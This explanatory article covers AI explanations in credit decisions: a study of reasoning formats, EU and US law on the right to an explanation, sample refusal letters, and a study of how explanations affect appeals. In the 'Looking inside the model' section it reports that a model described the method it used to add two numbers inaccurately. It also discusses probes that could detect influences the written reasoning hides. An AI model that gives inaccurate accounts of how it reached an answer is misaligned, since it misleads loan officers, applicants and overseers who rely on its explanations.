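| Format | Preferred overall | Reported an error in a correct text | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Steps chosen by majority vote among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
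| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

More people preferred the plan than any other format, but they were much better at finding errors in plain steps. They also did well with smaller questions, but reported more errors that weren't there. People most often chose smaller questions as the format that made errors easiest to locate. As with the explanations of meals that Buçinca and colleagues tested, people's preferences did not show which format worked best.

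The exact percentages are uncertain. In this part of the study, each person judged each format only once, so a few people could account for the difference between 7.7 and 20.8 percent. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the smaller questions and the templates, so the formats didn't all contain the same errors. People also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could have spotted an error by comparing them.

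Lim and colleagues treat the text as something for people to check and don't claim that it records how GPT-5 worked. The loan officer can sensibly read it the same way. If a step lists two missed payments and the file shows only one, the officer has found a mistake, whether or not that step influenced the recommendation. But an officer who finds no mistake still doesn't know whether the manager's note influenced the recommendation.

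### Looking inside the model

Some researchers study a model's internal computations to find out what influenced an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

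A simpler tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise one kind of information in the model's internal numbers. The most useful result for ordinary users might be a warning, shown beside the explanation, that the manager's note seems to have affected the recommendation although the explanation doesn't mention it. Young says only that such methods may detect gaps that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. In 2026 these methods are still mainly tools for researchers. A lender that rents its model from another company usually can't see the internal numbers, so the provider would have to run the probe.

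The lender can already test the effect of the manager's note without a probe. It can run the model several times with the note and several times without it, then tell the officer if the recommendation changes.

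## When does the law require an explanation, and what must it contain?

In the EU and the United States, a lender can sometimes refuse an applicant at first without giving a reason, with a message such as "We are unable to offer you a loan", but it must be able to give reasons when the applicant asks. A lender will probably break the law if it stores only a score and its staff can't say what produced it. Neither legal system requires a separate explainer, so a lender could use a readable model instead.

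### The Dun & Bradstreet case

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this phrase created a right to an explanation of the decision, because the GDPR mentions such an explanation only in its preamble. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues considered such a right not legally binding. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) still described the question as unsettled.

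The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) settled this question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had rated her as not creditworthy. It told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

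An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h), but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought CK had already received enough information. When CK challenged this, the Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the information.

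The CJEU instead requires a company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a complicated system doesn't excuse the company from this duty. The judges reasoned that people need to know the reasons for an automated decision to make effective use of their GDPR right to contest it.

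The judges also suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. They did not say that this would always be enough.

A company that says the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was involved.

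The article *Dun & Bradstreet* calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest decisions, because it excludes in-depth technical disclosure and adds a burdensome procedure for weighing secrets. This criticism fits CK's case well. A short explanation is easier to read than a formula but harder to check, and CK had received one that didn't match the outcome. With the lender's formula, an adviser could confirm the refused applicant's 35 in a minute.

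### How much of the decision has to be automated?

The GDPR right to an explanation mainly covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A credit agency could therefore say that it only calculates scores, while the lender could say that a person made the decision. The CJEU closed most of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The score itself counts as an automated decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

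A loan officer who really weighs each file might still take the lender outside the GDPR right. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold, which Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, considers much clearer. Automated processing only has to be involved in the credit assessment. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a further right:

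| EU law | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision is solely automated and has serious effects | The logic involved, its significance and its likely consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing of personal data is involved in a credit assessment | The logic, risks and effects of the assessment, a chance to comment, and a review by a person |
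| AI Act, Article 86 | A high-risk AI system's output leads to a decision with serious adverse effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), so nobody yet knows how courts will interpret them.

The AI Act's *Article 86* has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, did not change that date, but it postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before then. A system already in use by that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, so a lender that keeps its present model may never have to give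 anyone an Article 86 explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring at all, which is probably too strong. "To the extent" suggests that credit applicants could still use it for anything the other laws leave out, such as how the lender divided the work between the program and the loan officer. *Déjà vu?* similarly finds that Article 86 complements the GDPR.

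The GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Reason codes in the United States

US law has required lenders to explain credit refusals since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons, either in the refusal or on request. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score. The rule applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision.

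Lenders usually give the reasons as short standard phrases, called reason codes. The official commentary on Regulation B says that more than four are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It allows a lender to choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

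This is simple for a points score, where each factor has its own points. The lender's formula has a term that belongs to both debt and missed payments, so the lender needs a way to split it, such as Shapley values. Suppose the reference applicant, who scores 60, is typical of all applicants. Suppose also that the typical person who only just passes has an income of 36, debt of 30 percent and one missed payment, for a score of 50. The refused applicant's shares are then:

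| Compared with | Missed payment | Debt | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical applicant | −11 | −9 | −5 | −25 |
| Someone who only just passes | 0 | −12 | −3 | −15 |

The list of reasons in the second row leaves out the missed payment, because people who only just pass have usually missed a payment too. Both comparisons seem to fit the commentary, but only the first would let an applicant discover that their file contains somebody else's missed payment.

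The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance on complex models in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders can't use an algorithm so complex that they are unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that ticking the nearest phrase on a sample form isn't enough if the phrase doesn't reflect the actual reason. The bureau withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, but the statute still requires lenders to give reasons, however complex their models are. Lenders now have less official guidance on how specific those reasons must be. States are also adding their own rules, including Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

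### Three letters to the same applicant

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, says that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. This is a good test for a letter under any of these laws. Suppose again that the missed payment is somebody else's and the applicant's true income is 32, so the correct score is 50.

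Under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, the lender might write:

> A computer program gave your application 35 points, and we lend to people with at least 50. It used your income (30,000), your debt (45 percent of income) and one missed payment (March, credit card). The missed payment and your debt lowered your score most. You would have qualified with debt of 26 percent, or with no missed payment and an income of 32,000. You can comment on this assessment, ask a member of staff to explain it, and ask us to review it.

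The applicant can spot both errors and knows that correcting them would change the result. The letter contains more than the law clearly requires. A lender could try to rely on the CJEU's suggestion and write only that debt of 26 percent would have led to approval. That would be true, but the applicant would not learn about the missed payment from the letter. The judges also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, which is a good argument against such a short letter. The applicant could also ask for a copy of the data under a separate part of Article 15.

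A US lender that compares the applicant with a typical one might write:

> We are unable to approve your application. Our principal reasons are delinquent past or present credit obligations, excessive obligations in relation to income, and income insufficient for the amount of credit requested.

The letter gives the applicant enough information to suspect a mistake, but it doesn't say which payment was involved or how much each reason mattered. If the information came from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, another US law, requires the lender to name the agency, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. An applicant whose file is correct learns much less, because the letter doesn't say how far their debt would have to fall for them to be approved.

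A letter that followed only Article 86 could be shorter still:

> A computer program scored your application and recommended refusal. A loan officer read your file and made the decision. The main elements were a missed payment, your debt and your income.

Of the three letters, only this one states that a person was responsible. But it contains no figures the applicant can check, and Article 86 itself doesn't include a right to have the decision reviewed.

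### Is a technical explanation enough?

Górski argues that technical explanations are often a "regulatory fiction", meaning that companies comply on paper while customers learn nothing they can use. People expect a judge to explain a ruling with the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, not with a description of which neurons fired. A judge who consults an expert can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided it. Górski thinks a bank that uses a credit agency's score should meet the same standard, so the right to an explanation should include a justification that gives the legal and contractual grounds for refusing credit.

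Some of the evidence for this comes from studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret highlights marking the passages of text that had most influenced a model. That is a good reason not to send an applicant a list of SHAP values, but it is weaker evidence against the European letter above, which puts the results of technical methods into ordinary language.

A justification on its own would be worse, because it can hide the real reasons for the decision. The CJEU's words "actually applied" seem to rule out such a justification. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view to Górski's and argues that explainable AI is essential for meeting the GDPR's transparency duties. The two views can be combined, because a lender with a black-box model needs a technical method to find out what counted against the applicant, and then a person or a program to turn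 the result into a useful letter. Górski suggests that a language model could write the letter, with logical rules to limit its mistakes.

*An Uninterpretable Right* raises the more basic objection that legal explanations presuppose clear causes and good reasons, which most modern machine-learning systems can't meaningfully provide. This may be true of a large language model that decides on loans, but it is less convincing for a lender with a table of financial data, since readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones on such data.

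According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research that tries to connect the law to the available explanation methods fails to do so. One difficulty is that laws have different purposes, so an explanation that helps a court assign liability for a faulty product may be useless to a borrower. In earlier work, Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived separate requirements from data protection, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability.

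Some researchers are trying to fill this gap. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how well they could meet the AI Act's requirements. The ranking can help a company rule out unsuitable methods, but it can't show that a particular letter is lawful, because the same method can produce different reasons. The two lists of US reasons above came from one method, with only the comparison group changed. Guidance from regulators may be more useful. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on the right to explanation in April 2026 (Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus, *What Dutch AI Decision-Making Guidance Means For Cos*, 2026).

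### Fewer appeals

If the purpose of an explanation is to help people contest decisions, it matters whether they do. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked in general, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives their average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale:

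| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached the recommendation | 4.33 |

Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 when people got an explanation. The study attributes most of the increase in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

This could be a benefit, because appeals take time and money, and someone who learns that a ruling was sound has less reason to appeal. But an explanation could also discourage people who have good grounds to appeal. The results give some reason for this worry, because a general account of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation itself. A general account can't show people whether the ruling in their own case was right, so much of its effect may come from the politeness of offering an explanation.

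The participants only imagined the ruling, and even with an explanation their average answer stayed above the middle of the scale. People who had lost money or custody of a child might react differently. To find out which interpretation is correct, researchers would need to include some mistaken rulings and count the appeals against them separately. A good explanation should reduce appeals against sound rulings and increase appeals against mistaken ones.
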